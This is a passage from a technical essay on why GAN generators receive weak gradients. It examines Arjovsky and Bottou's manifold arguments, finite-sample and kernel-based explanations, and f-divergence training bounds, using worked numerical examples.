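Arjovsky and Bottou studied what happens to the generator's gradient as a trained discriminator approaches the optimum. A discriminator's loss, −V, cannot fall below 2 log 2 − 2·JSD, so if the real and generated distributions overlapped, the loss should level off above zero. When Arjovsky and Bottou trained discriminators to convergence, the loss went to zero instead, which suggested that the JSD was at its maximum.

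Their explanation is that real and generated images each lie on a very thin surface in the space of all possible images, and two such surfaces almost never coincide over any extended region. A discriminator can therefore separate real from generated images perfectly while its output stays constant around almost every sample. A network close enough to this discriminator gives almost no gradient to a generator trained with the minimax loss.

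### Two thin surfaces in a large space

The argument assumes that real data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface of any number of dimensions. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, but almost all combinations of them look like static, and photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways. Arjovsky and Bottou cite earlier work as strong evidence for this premise but do not prove it.

There is a proof that the generator's samples occupy zero volume in the 12,288-dimensional output space. Suppose the generator takes 100 noise values as input and uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so its outputs lie on a flat piece of at most 100 dimensions. The number of patterns is finite, so all the samples lie on a finite number of these pieces. Together the pieces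 have zero volume, just as sheets of paper with no thickness would take up no room in a box. The proof also covers smooth increasing activation functions such as tanh.

The result depends on the generator being an ordinary neural network. Sinn and Rawat prove in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* that a continuous function of a single random number can reproduce a distribution that covers a square or cube. Their construction uses space-filling curves, which are not differentiable.

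To show that two thin surfaces rarely line up, Arjovsky and Bottou shift each one by an independent random amount, which can be arbitrarily small. With probability 1, the shifted surfaces either miss each other or cross at an angle. They miss if their dimensions add up to less than the dimension of the space. In a 12,288-dimensional space, for example, the surface of a 100-dimensional generator misses any data surface of fewer than 12,188 dimensions. When the surfaces do cross, they meet in a lower-dimensional set, as two planes in a room cross along a line, and a random sample has zero probability of landing there.

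A trained generator's position is not random, however, because training moves it towards the data. A perfect generator would lie exactly on the data surface, so the lemma describes generators that are still slightly off it. These plausibly include any that finite training produces.

The alignment condition is also stricter than the divergence requires. By Arjovsky and Bottou's definition, two circles that touch at one point "perfectly align", although that point has zero probability. *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) substitutes "positive alignment", in which the surfaces share a region of positive length, area or volume, and proves that the JSD falls below log 2 only when they share such a region.

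The premise about real data matters more for the gradient than for the divergence. If real data had positive density everywhere and only the generated data lay on a lower-dimensional surface, that surface would still have zero probability under the real distribution, so the JSD would still be log 2. But a perfect discriminator would have to output 0 on the surface and 1 right beside it, which no continuous network can do. A JSD of log 2 therefore doesn't guarantee the empty space around generated samples that a flat discriminator requires.

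### A perfect discriminator with no slope

If the two surfaces are bounded and do not touch, there is a smallest distance δ between them. Arjovsky and Bottou construct a discriminator that outputs 1 within δ/3 of the real surface and 0 within δ/3 of the generated one, with a smooth transition in between. It classifies every sample correctly. Moving a generated sample by less than δ/3 does not change the discriminator's output, so its gradient there is zero. For the parallel lines at 0 and θ, this discriminator outputs 1 up to θ/3 and 0 from 2θ/3 onwards. When the surfaces cross, a similar construction uses a margin that varies from point to point and shrinks to zero at the crossing.

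The theorems prove that a flat perfect discriminator exists, but they don't prove that training finds it. If D is differentiable, its slope must be zero wherever it equals 0, because it cannot go below 0. But a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so a trained network only approaches a perfect discriminator, and as it does, its logit can have almost any slope at the generated samples.

As the modified Gaussian example showed, the discriminator's objective does not determine which slope the discriminator will have. Arjovsky and Bottou themselves write that "whatever happens elsewhere is irrelevant" to the cost, referring to points outside the two supports. For the parallel lines, the slope that matters to the generator is the one across the gap, where there are no samples.

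Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, turn this into a general objection. If a discriminator can be any function, all functions that agree on the training samples have the same loss. So if an optimum exists, there are infinitely many, including some whose gradients are zero, uninformative or undefined.

Training does select one function, because the network's architecture and starting weights determine how a change at one sample spreads to nearby points. Franceschi and colleagues studied this in the limit of infinitely wide networks, where the spread follows a fixed formula called the neural tangent kernel. They proved that gradient descent then leads to a single function defined over the whole space, which is differentiable everywhere or almost everywhere, depending on the activation function. This guarantees that the gradient exists,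 but not that it is large or points the right way. In their main experiments, gradients from such discriminators moved generated points towards eight clusters of real ones, but those experiments used two other losses instead of the original GAN loss.

Papers still present the flat discriminator as the expected outcome. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) attributes vanishing gradients to an optimal discriminator that forms a steep boundary between the supports and is nearly flat around generated samples. Zhao's more cautious claim, that a generator "may receive weak or unstable gradients" when the supports are separated, is closer to what the theorems establish.

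### The bound on the minimax gradient

Arjovsky and Bottou then consider a network D that is close to the flat perfect discriminator D*. They measure closeness by adding the difference in value to the difference in slope at each point and taking the largest total over the whole space. If this total is less than ε, the minimax gradient satisfies

size of the gradient < M × ε / (1 − ε)

Here M² is an upper bound on the average squared norm of the generator's Jacobian over the noise z. M may differ between generators, but it stays fixed while the discriminator trains against a frozen generator.

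The proof uses the chain rule. Up to sign, the gradient of log(1 − D) for one sample is the slope of D times the generator's Jacobian, divided by 1 − D. At a generated sample, D* and its slope are both zero, and D is within ε of D* in both value and slope, so the slope of D is below ε and 1 − D is above 1 − ε. Averaging over samples gives the bound.

Suppose M is 50. With ε = 0.1 the gradient is below 5.6, with ε = 0.01 it is below 0.51, and with ε = 0.0001 it is below 0.005. If M were 5,000, the bound at ε = 0.01 would be about 51, which is too large to show much about whether the generator can learn. The bound guarantees a vanishing gradient only as ε goes to zero for a fixed generator.

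The argument is weak because ε also bounds the slope of D, which cross-entropy does not control. In the parallel-lines example with a gap of θ = 0.001, suppose the logit falls linearly from 7 on the real data to −7 on the generated data and continues at the same rate just beyond. D is then within 0.001 of the correct value on every sample, but the logit's slope is −14,000, which gives D a slope of about −12.7 at the generated line. The bound does not apply because ε would have to exceed 12.7. The minimax gradient is about 12.8, far from zero, and correctly pushes θ down.

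If the discriminator keeps training until the logits are 20 and −20, the minimax gradient drops to about 0.00008, even though the logit's slope has steepened to −40,000. As with the two Gaussians, D shrinks much faster than the slope grows. More generally, if the logit gradient is at most L and D is below ε at every generated sample, the minimax gradient is at most L × M × ε. This version of the argument doesn't assume that D has the same slope as D*, and it doesn't use manifolds.

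The conclusion about the minimax loss is therefore more robust than its proof, but the cause is output saturation. The geometry of the supports explains why saturation can continue without limit. For the two overlapping bell curves four units apart, the optimal D at the centre of the generated data is 0.000335, and lowering it further would worsen the discriminator's objective. If the supports are disjoint, the discriminator can always improve its objective by lowering D on the generated data.

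*When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026) studies adversarial training for networks that solve physics equations. Its kernel analysis also gives the minimax generator's signal as D times the slope of the logit.

The bound has another problem when the surfaces cross, because ε cannot be small over the whole space. Near the crossing, D should be close to 1 on one surface and close to 0 on the other. A continuous network has only one value at the crossing, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere nearby. Arjovsky and Bottou remark that other norms would also work in place of the largest error. Crossing surfaces would need a norm that averages the error over samples, since only a small share of samples lie near the crossing.

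### Frozen generators and new discriminators

To test the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero at all three stages, and its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even with the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples they describe as remarkably good.

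They also measured the gradient each generator would have received. Under the minimax loss, this gradient shrank quickly, by as much as five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. This agrees with the bound, but it doesn't show that the discriminator became flat in the sense of the theorems. If D at the generated samples falls from 0.5 to 0.000005, a logit of about −12.2, the change in the loss's slope with respect to the logit is enough to shrink the gradient by five orders of magnitude.

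Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew instead. This result is more informative about the logit because the slope of this loss is always between −1 and 0. Starting from −0.5, the slope can at most double in size, and the Jacobian of a frozen generator does not change. Any larger growth must come from logit gradients that became steeper or agreed more closely across samples. If the logit had gone flat around the generated samples, the gradient would have shrunk under both losses. The discriminators in this experiment therefore separated the data without their logits going flat around the generated samples.

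A large gradient isn't necessarily useful. Arjovsky and Bottou report that the gradients also became noisier, and that updating the generator with them made its samples notably worse. The experiment doesn't show whether these updates pointed in the wrong direction or were too large.

The test also gives the discriminator far more training than it would normally get between generator updates. The amount of training that causes problems depends on the method. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* fine-tunes a generator that turns noise into an image gradually, using a discriminator that scores the direction of each small change instead of the finished image. With 8 discriminator updates per generator update, training diverged and FID was about 295. With 16 updates FID was 3.63, and with 32 it was 3.68, although learning was slower. These results show that adversarial training can work with a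 discriminator kept close to its optimum, but they do not carry over to an ordinary GAN, because this method's least-squares loss and its linear dependence on the proposed direction keep the gradient from vanishing when the discriminator is optimal.

### Why the non-saturating gradient might be unstable

The bound fails for the non-saturating loss because the gradient of −log D divides the slope of D by D itself. Near a perfect discriminator both quantities approach zero at the generated samples, and their ratio could be anything. (Arjovsky and Bottou separately derived which combination of divergences this gradient lowers when the discriminator is optimal.)

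Arjovsky and Bottou model the instability by treating the discriminator's errors as random noise. At each point, the errors in D and in its slope are Gaussian variables with mean zero, and all these variables are independent. The gradient is then a ratio of two independent Gaussians, which follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. An average of independent Cauchy variables is as spread out as a single one, so a larger batch would not make the gradient more reliable. The distribution is also centred on zero, so the updates would favour no direction.

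Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong, and it fails badly for a sigmoid discriminator. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the logit gradient, so the slope and D shrink together. If D is 0.0001 and the logit gradient is 3, the slope is about 0.0003 and the ratio of slope to D is about 3. If D falls to 0.00000001 with the same logit gradient, the ratio is still about 3. Under the independence assumption, the slope could stay at 0.0003 while D fell, giving a ratio of 30,000. Gaussian errors around zero would also make D negative half the time, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

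The theorem therefore shows how extreme gradients could arise, but it does not describe an actual network's errors. The frozen-generator experiment is better evidence of instability because it measured the gradients' growth and noise directly. The logit itself may become steep and irregular as the discriminator trains for a long time, which would fit both the experiment and the sigmoid.

### Finite samples without thin surfaces

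Sinn and Rawat argue that the manifold premises are unnecessary. A GAN never trains on the true data distribution, only on a finite set of examples. They derive the optimal discriminator for n real and n generated samples:

D(x) = (number of real samples at x) / (number of real and generated samples at x)

If both distributions are continuous, no real sample coincides with a generated one, so D is 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one. Its value is arbitrary everywhere else.

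Suppose we draw three real values, −1.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and three generated values, −0.5, 0.3 and 1.4, from the same bell curve. Because the true distributions are identical, the optimal discriminator for them outputs 0.5 everywhere. But the optimal discriminator for these six numbers classifies them perfectly, and the JSD between the two sets is log 2. Drawing fresh generated samples at every step would not remove the problem, as the earlier case of a Gaussian and its own samples showed.

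Sinn and Rawat conclude that the discrete training objective is the "primary reason for vanishing gradients". Like the manifold argument, theirs shows that a perfect discriminator exists, but not that a network will learn one. They acknowledge that limited capacity and incomplete training can prevent a network from reaching this optimum.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, made the finite-sample point independently and showed how it depends on the discriminator's capacity. For a discriminator with p parameters, the training objective is within ε of its true value once the number of samples reaches roughly p log p / ε², up to constants and other logarithmic factors. A small discriminator therefore cannot exploit the gaps between samples. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, however, p/ε² alone is 100 million, more images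 than most GANs train on. With fewer samples than the bound requires, the theorem no longer rules out a discriminator memorising its data, though it doesn't follow that one will.

Large discriminators memorise their training images. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), Brock, Donahue and Simonyan tested the discriminators of BigGAN, a large image GAN, on ImageNet. Accuracy was above 98% on training images but only 50–55% on held-out images, no better than guessing. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) found that a discriminator trained on 1,000 face photographs overfitted even when randomly altered copies of the images were used in training. A discriminator that used features from pretrained networks did better on held-out photographs.

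BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training data and separated it from generated images almost perfectly, yet the generator still learned, improving the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4. BigGAN used the hinge loss, under which the generator's loss is −a, where a is the discriminator's logit. The slope of this loss with respect to a is constant, so the gradient could have vanished only if the logit itself were flat. BigGAN also limited how steep the discriminator could be, so its success does not show that an unconstrained discriminator would have worked as well.

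In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 with the non-saturating loss on different-sized subsets of 70,000 face photographs. Every run started the same way, but the discriminator's logits for real and generated images eventually drifted apart, and FID began to worsen around the time they no longer overlapped enough. This happened earlier with smaller training sets. The discriminator also began to give held-out real photographs scores like those of generated images. The surface on which faces lie has the same dimension however many photographs one collects, so the manifold premises cannot explain why smaller training sets failed sooner.

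In these runs the generator still received a nonzero gradient, but it carried little information about how to improve. Karras and colleagues describe the gradients as becoming very simplistic, because the discriminator responded to only a handful of features and left the generator free to produce nonsense elsewhere in the image.

Finite samples do not fully explain the discriminator's perfect accuracy either. In the frozen-generator experiment, some discriminators reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations of one batch each. Unless the dataset was very small, they were seeing most images for the first time, so they could not have memorised them. They must have found a difference between real and generated images that also held for new examples, as the manifold argument predicts.

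## Whether a constant divergence means a zero gradient

In the frozen-generator experiment, the generator's gradient shrank under the minimax loss and grew under the non-saturating loss. The generators, and therefore the JSD, were the same in both cases, so a constant JSD can't by itself determine the size of the gradient. The usual argument nevertheless infers a zero gradient from a constant JSD. In the Wasserstein GAN paper, Arjovsky and colleagues write that gradients become more reliable as the discriminator improves, but that "the true gradient is 0" because the JSD is locally saturated. This explains a weak training signal only if the generator's update is the gradient of the JSD.

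### Two different gradients

The gradient of the JSD measures how the divergence changes with the generator's parameters θ when the discriminator moves to its new optimum for each θ, whereas the training gradient measures how the generator's loss changes with θ while the discriminator stays fixed.

At a well-behaved optimum, the gradient of the minimax loss is exactly twice the gradient of the JSD. The factor of 2 comes from the identity V(D*) = 2·JSD − 2 log 2. If the discriminator D* that is optimal for the current θ is held fixed while θ varies, V(D*, θ) never rises above 2·JSD(θ) − 2 log 2, because a fixed discriminator can't score higher than one optimised for the new θ. The two are equal at the current θ, and smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch. This explains the factor of 2 between the minimax gradients and the JSD slopes calculated earlier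 for the two bell curves.

Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, call this property gradient matching and extend it to all f-divergences, which are measures built from density ratios. They conclude that if a strong discriminator gives a weak gradient, the divergence must have a weak gradient too, as the JSD does. Their derivation assumes that both distributions have smooth densities that are positive everywhere. They acknowledge that GANs often violate this assumption, because the generator turns a few noise values into a sample with many more coordinates. They recommend adding noise throughout the generator, including at its output.

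The match can fail in two ways. First, the generator may not be minimising V. The non-saturating loss is a different function, so its gradient need not match that of the JSD. Shannon and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, its gradient matches that of another divergence, KL(p_mix‖p_data), where p_mix is the equal mixture of real and generated data. That divergence is infinite when the supports are disjoint, so it has no gradient there.

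The other is that on disjoint supports a sigmoid discriminator never reaches its optimum. A perfect discriminator would give a minimax gradient of zero wherever the gradient exists, which is consistent with the constant JSD, but a nearly perfect one can give a nonzero gradient. In the earlier example of parallel lines 0.001 apart, the minimax gradient was 12.8.

Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which the optimum exists and the gradients still differ. They use a least-squares GAN, which replaces cross-entropy with squared errors. The discriminator's output f should be 1 on real data and −1 on generated data, and the generator minimises f², pushing its samples' outputs towards 0. With one real point at 0 and one generated point at θ, the optimal discriminator outputs −1 on the generated point for every nonzero θ. The generator's loss is therefore always 1 for these values, and its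 derivative is zero if the discriminator adapts to each θ. If the discriminator is instead fixed and happens to be a straight line between the two points, its slope is −2/θ and the generator's gradient is 2 × (−1) × (−2/θ) = 4/θ. For θ = 2 the gradient is 2, and gradient descent moves the generated point towards the real one.

They attribute the difference to alternating updates, which ignore how the discriminator would respond to a change in θ. That is only part of the explanation, because the fixed discriminator would also give no gradient if the generator minimised the discriminator's objective. The generator's loss would then be −(f + 1)², whose slope is zero at f = −1. Ignoring the discriminator's response matters here because the two networks have different objectives.

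### Two points and a straight-line logit

The original GAN losses show the same difference on an even simpler problem. (The numbers in this example are the author's own calculation.) Put all the real data at x = +1 and all the generated data at x = −1. The generator's only parameter is the position of its point, so its Jacobian is 1. The discriminator has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its logit is a(x) = wx. Its objective is then

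V = log sigmoid(w) + log(1 − sigmoid(−w)) = −2 log(1 + e^(−w))

Train the discriminator by gradient flow, which is gradient ascent in infinitely small steps. After training time t, the weight satisfies

dw/dt = 2 / (1 + e^w), and therefore w + e^w = 2t + 1

For large t the exponential dominates, so w grows roughly like log(2t). The weight never stops growing, because increasing it always brings V closer to its maximum of 0.

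The logit's slope at the generated point is w, so multiplying it by each loss's slope gives a minimax gradient of −w × sigmoid(−w) and a non-saturating gradient of −w × (1 − sigmoid(−w)).

| Training time t | Weight w | True JSD | JSD minus the discriminator's estimate | Minimax gradient | Non-saturating gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.693 | 0.240 | −0.278 | −1.03 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 0.693 | 0.0051 | −0.0268 | −5.25 |
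| 10,000 | 9.90 | 0.693 | 0.00005 | −0.000495 | −9.90 |

The JSD is log 2 throughout, so its gradient with respect to the generated point's position is zero. All the training gradients are negative, so gradient descent moves the point to the right, towards the real data. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the minimax gradient shrinks by a factor of 54, while the non-saturating gradient almost doubles. In the limit, the minimax gradient goes to zero, which matches the gradient of the JSD.

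At t = 0 both gradients are zero because the untrained discriminator is flat. The minimax gradient peaks near t = 2 and then declines, so a minimax generator does best with a discriminator that has trained briefly. The non-saturating gradient has no such peak.

Franceschi and colleagues derive the same logarithmic growth for a discriminator output that follows a single equation of this kind. They say it is an open problem to find an exact solution for a wide network trained with the original GAN loss on many samples.

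In the same example, a non-saturating generator step of size 0.1 at t = 100 moves the generated point from −1 to −0.475. With the discriminator unchanged, the estimated JSD falls from 0.688 to 0.651, although the true JSD is still log 2. The step lowers the estimate by making the discriminator less accurate, and it does so by moving the point closer to the data. A step of size 0.5 would move the point to 1.62, past the real data at 1, because the gradient depends on the logit's slope and does not measure the remaining distance. The estimate would then be −3.60, but a divergence cannot be negative.

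*GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) describes this cycle in actual training. The discriminator's objective approximates a divergence after its own update, then becomes negative or very small after the generator's update, when the discriminator is no longer optimal. The paper compares the process to projected gradient descent, which takes a step outside the permitted region and then returns to it.

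### Synthetic lines in many dimensions

The experiment by Fedus and colleagues with data along a line, described earlier, tested the parallel-lines thought experiment on real networks. The data were Gaussian, and the generator could also produce only points on a line. It could represent the data exactly, but its initial line would almost never meet the data's line. The JSD would then be log 2 for every nearby setting of the generator, so gradient descent on the JSD would fail.

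They trained each model for 200,000 generator steps, normally with five discriminator updates per step, and averaged the results over 1,000 random starts. They measured the match with the squared distance between Gaussians that FID uses, computed directly on the points' coordinates. Both distributions were Gaussian, so a distance of zero would mean a perfect match.

The non-saturating GAN reached the data's line, and it also did so in a two-dimensional illustration that started from parallel lines, as in the original thought experiment. The illustration shows individual runs, which are enough to refute a claim that this is impossible but give little evidence of how reliably it happens.

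The averaged results were less favourable to the non-saturating GAN. As the number of dimensions rose with the learning rate held constant, it fitted the data less well than the other methods, and it was the most sensitive to training settings. In a variant where the generator had more noise values than it needed, some poor starting points led to mode collapse, in which the generator reproduces only a small part of the data's variety. Adding a gradient penalty, which controls how steep the discriminator can be, made training more robust and reduced the harm, noted earlier, from 100 discriminator updates per step.

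Fedus and colleagues explain the success by noting that the JSD depends on densities, whereas GAN losses depend on samples. This explanation is incomplete, because a loss computed from samples reproduces the JSD if the discriminator can be any function. The generator also needs a discriminator whose logit slopes across the empty space between the lines, and their small ReLU network evidently provided one. All their experiments used the non-saturating loss, so the results don't show whether a minimax generator would also have reached the line with an imperfect discriminator.

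### Two readings of a flat curve

The Wasserstein GAN paper contains similar evidence from photographs. The estimated JSD often stayed near 0.69 during training, while a convolutional generator (DCGAN) using the non-saturating loss produced increasingly better samples.

Arjovsky and colleagues took the curve to show that the JSD saturates. In some runs with an estimate near log 2 the samples were recognisable, and in others the generator collapsed to a single nonsensical image. They reached the same conclusions when they plotted the generator's loss instead of the discriminator's. Because the estimate can be the same for good and useless generators, researchers can't use it to judge whether training is working.

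The same curve can also be read as evidence against the vanishing-gradient explanation, because the samples should not have improved if the generator had been following the gradient of a saturated JSD. Franceschi and colleagues argue this about GANs in general. They note that the theory predicts zero gradients on finite training sets, yet DCGAN trained adequately without a new loss or a constrained discriminator. The plot supports both readings, which are compatible because one concerns the JSD as a measure of progress and the other concerns it as the source of the gradient.

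The lecture note *Jensen-Shannon and the Mutual Information* is less charitable about how the generator could improve. It argues that when the supports are disjoint, the generator minimises a lower bound on a constant. A perfect bound would give it no useful gradient, so any signal must come from a discriminator too weak to make the bound tight, and GANs therefore "kind of work by accident". The two-point example supports this for the minimax loss, whose gradient is roughly the gap between the JSD and its estimate, multiplied by the logit's slope. That gradient disappears as the gap closes. But the non-saturating gradient rises from 5.25 to 9.90 as the gap shrinks from 0.0051 to 0.00005. With that loss, the discriminator must still be imperfect, as a sigmoid discriminator always is, but it doesn't have to be weak.

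### How the architecture determines the slope

The two-point example assumed a straight-line logit, which guaranteed a useful slope. The GAN objective doesn't guarantee one. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes vanishing gradients from uninformative ones. In the paper's terms, a vanishing gradient approaches zero in size, typically because of the loss slope. An uninformative gradient may be large, but its direction carries no information about where the real data are.

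Zhou and colleagues attribute the uninformative gradient to the unrestricted optimal discriminator, whose value at each point depends only on the two densities there. If a generated sample has no real data immediately around it, the discriminator's values near that sample do not depend on how far away the real data lie or in which direction. The gradient can be uninformative even when the supports are identical. In their example, two distributions assign different probabilities to the same set of isolated points. The loss slope does not vanish there, but the optimal discriminator still gives no information about which way a sample should move.

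The optimal discriminator isn't unique on a finite training set, so Franceschi and colleagues study the function that gradient descent finds.

The neural tangent kernel, written k(x, y), measures how much a training step that changes the network's output at y also changes its output at x. It is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the output's derivatives at x and at y. The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network but stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the trained discriminator is its starting function plus a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each training sample. The loss determines the weights, and the architecture determines the kernel's shape, which in turn determines the discriminator's slope at the generated samples.

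In the two-point example, changing the kernel can greatly change the logit's slope at the generated point even when the logits at both points stay the same (again the author's own calculation). Suppose training stops when the logits are 5.28 and −5.28, their values at t = 100. Every discriminator with these outputs has the same loss and gives the same estimate of the JSD. The straight-line logit has a slope of 5.28 at the generated point. With a bell-shaped kernel of width 1, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the slope is 1.65. With a width of 0.2, it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, because a kernel centred on the real point has almost no effect two units away. The non-saturating loss can't compensate for a slope that small.

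For ReLU networks, the proof that the wide-network discriminator has a gradient almost everywhere requires layers with bias terms. Without them, the network has a kink at the origin.

Franceschi and colleagues' clearest result about what the generator minimises is for a simpler loss, the difference between the discriminator's average outputs on real and generated data. If the discriminator restarts from zero before every generator step and trains for a fixed time, generated points that can move independently follow the gradient of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD compares two distributions by averaging the kernel over each. For single points x and y, its square is k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y). With the bell-shaped kernel of width 1, this is 1.73 for points two units apart and 0.79 for points one unit apart, while the JSD is log 2 in both cases. From this, they argue that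 useful gradients don't require the Wasserstein GAN's Lipschitz constraint, which limits the discriminator's steepness. But the theorem doesn't cover the minimax or non-saturating loss.

They first tested whether the infinite-width theory describes ordinary networks. They trained three-hidden-layer ReLU discriminators of various widths for ten gradient steps on fixed real and generated points. Discriminators of standard width already resembled the infinite-width prediction, and wider ones matched it more closely.

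The eight-cluster experiments mentioned earlier used the average-difference loss and the least-squares loss, and compared ReLU discriminators with and without bias terms, at finite and infinite width. They also tested a bell-shaped kernel that did not come from a neural network. With the average-difference loss and an infinitely wide ReLU discriminator, the generated points matched the target perfectly. Finite networks did considerably worse. Removing the bias terms hurt performance with both losses, at both finite and infinite width, and produced abrupt streaks in the discriminator pointing towards the origin, where the theory predicts the kink. The ReLU kernel outperformed the bell-shaped one. The reported results were similar on other datasets, including handwritten digits and faces.

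These comparisons are direct evidence that architecture affects the generator's signal when the loss and data stay the same. They are weaker evidence about full GANs, because the generated points moved independently instead of sharing the parameters of a generator network. A network with a constant kernel also can't learn new features of its input the way ordinary discriminators do.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) drops the assumption of a constant kernel. It expresses a trained network's expected output through a kernel that changes during training, and it covers the stochastic optimisers people use in practice, including Adam. It describes a GAN's updates as corrections shaped by the discriminator's geometry, which is close to the view of Franceschi and colleagues but does not require infinite width. However, its smoothness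 assumption excludes ReLU networks, which worked best in the eight-cluster experiments.

### What a limited discriminator measures

If a real discriminator can't represent every function, its best achievable score defines a measure of distance other than the JSD. Arora and colleagues call one version the neural net distance, which is the largest difference in average output that any network of a given class can produce between two distributions. This distance can be small even when the JSD is at its maximum. For example, the JSD between a continuous distribution and a finite sample from it is at its maximum, but by the sample-size bound described earlier, a discriminator of limited size can barely separate the two once the sample is large enough.

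A limited discriminator therefore avoids the JSD's plateau but misses some differences between the real and generated distributions. If the generator produced only a fixed collection of images, and the collection were large enough, no discriminator of that size would detect the lack of variety. Arora and colleagues note that more training examples would not help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity.

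Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, describe more precisely what such a discriminator can detect. If it can only combine a fixed list of features linearly, the generator reaches the optimum once the average of every feature is the same for real and generated data, whichever f-divergence the objective uses. A neural network discriminator can learn its features, so the generator has to match averages over a much richer set.

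The straight-line logit's only feature is the position x, so the discriminator can only compare means. If the real data stays at 1 and the generator produces 0 and 2 with equal probability, the supports are disjoint and the JSD is log 2. But the means are equal, so the discriminator's best weight is w = 0, which gives an output of 0.5 everywhere and an estimated JSD of zero. The generator receives no gradient under either loss. The gradient vanishes here because the discriminator is too limited to detect the difference, whereas the usual explanation is that the discriminator separates the two distributions too well.

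A richer class of discriminators removes such blind spots. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that if linear combinations of the permitted discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function, a neural distance is zero only for identical distributions. Its guarantee that results from a finite sample carry over to the full distributions holds only when the class is small enough, so a designer has to balance the two requirements.

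Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, connect these restricted distances back to the JSD. If the permitted discriminator functions form a linear space, the generator minimises the JSD to the nearest distribution that shares the data's average value for each of those functions. That distribution may be very different from the data itself. When the restriction is a Lipschitz constraint, they obtain a hybrid of the JSD and the Wasserstein-1 distance. The hybrid lets an intermediate distribution Q do part of the work, and is the smallest possible value of

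Wasserstein-1 distance from the generated data to Q + JSD between Q and the real data

Unlike the JSD alone, this quantity changes continuously with the generator's parameters. Farnia and Tse propose this as the reason limiting the discriminator's steepness improves training even when the GAN keeps its original loss.

A continuous divergence can still give a weak gradient. If one real point and one generated point are a distance s apart, and the logit can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, direct calculation gives best logits of s/2 at the real point and −s/2 at the generated point. The estimated JSD is then log 2 − log(1 + e^(−s/2)), which falls smoothly to zero as the points meet, without the jump in the true JSD. But at s = 10 the generated point has a logit of −5, and even with the steepest permitted logit slope, the minimax gradient is 0.0067 in size, compared with 0.993 for the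 non-saturating loss.

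## Replacing Jensen-Shannon with other f-divergences

The JSD is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their densities. A 2016 method called f-GAN can train a generator with any of them. If the JSD's plateau causes the weak gradient, switching to another f-divergence does not remove the problem, because every f-divergence takes one fixed value, finite or infinite, on all pairs of distributions that do not overlap. A different f does change how much each generated sample contributes to the generator's gradient.

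### A bound that needs only samples

Write p for the density of the real data and q for the density of the generated data. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p‖q) = ∫ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) dx

where f is a convex function (one that curves upwards) with f(1) = 0. The ratio p/q averages 1 over generated samples, so convexity keeps the divergence from going below zero. The choice f(u) = u log u gives KL(real‖generated), and f(u) = −log u gives KL(generated‖real), often called the reverse KL.

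A GAN has samples but no densities, so Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, used a lower bound that needs only samples. It relies on the convex conjugate of f:

f*(t) = the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u

Geometrically, tu − f*(t) is the highest straight line of slope t that stays on or below the curve f. For f(u) = u log u the conjugate is e^(t−1), so the line of slope 1 is u − 1, which touches the curve at u = 1. Since the line never rises above the curve, f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t). Now put u = p(x)/q(x), let the discriminator choose the slope t = T(x) at each point, multiply by q(x) and integrate:

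D_f(p‖q) ≥ (average of T over real samples) − (average of f*(T) over generated samples)

The two sides are equal when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)), which is when the tangent line touches the curve at the true ratio. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) proves the bound using these tangent lines. The discriminator raises the right-hand side and the generator lowers it.

Some divergences restrict the range of T. For the reverse KL, for example, T must be negative. An output activation therefore maps the network's unbounded score v to an allowed value of T.

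| Divergence | f(u) | Output activation, T | Generator loss, −f*(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(real‖generated) | u log u | v | −e^(v−1) |
| KL(generated‖real) | −log u | −e^(−v) | 1 − v |
| Pearson chi-squared, ∫ (p − q)²/q | (u − 1)² | v | −v²/4 − v |
| Twice the JSD | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log 2 − log(1 + e^(−v)) | log 2 + log(1 − sigmoid(v)) |

The last row is the original minimax game with constants added, and v is the logit. The f-GAN paper's tables mistakenly swap the Pearson integral with that of the Neyman chi-squared, a related divergence, and label the last f as the JSD instead of twice the JSD. The supplement also omits a minus sign from the exponent in the reverse KL activation.

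With the Pearson loss, the optimal discriminator score is 2(p/q − 1), which never falls below −2. If an imperfect discriminator gives a sample a score below −2, the slope of the loss changes sign and the generator learns to lower the score further instead of raising it.

### What f-GAN's experiments found

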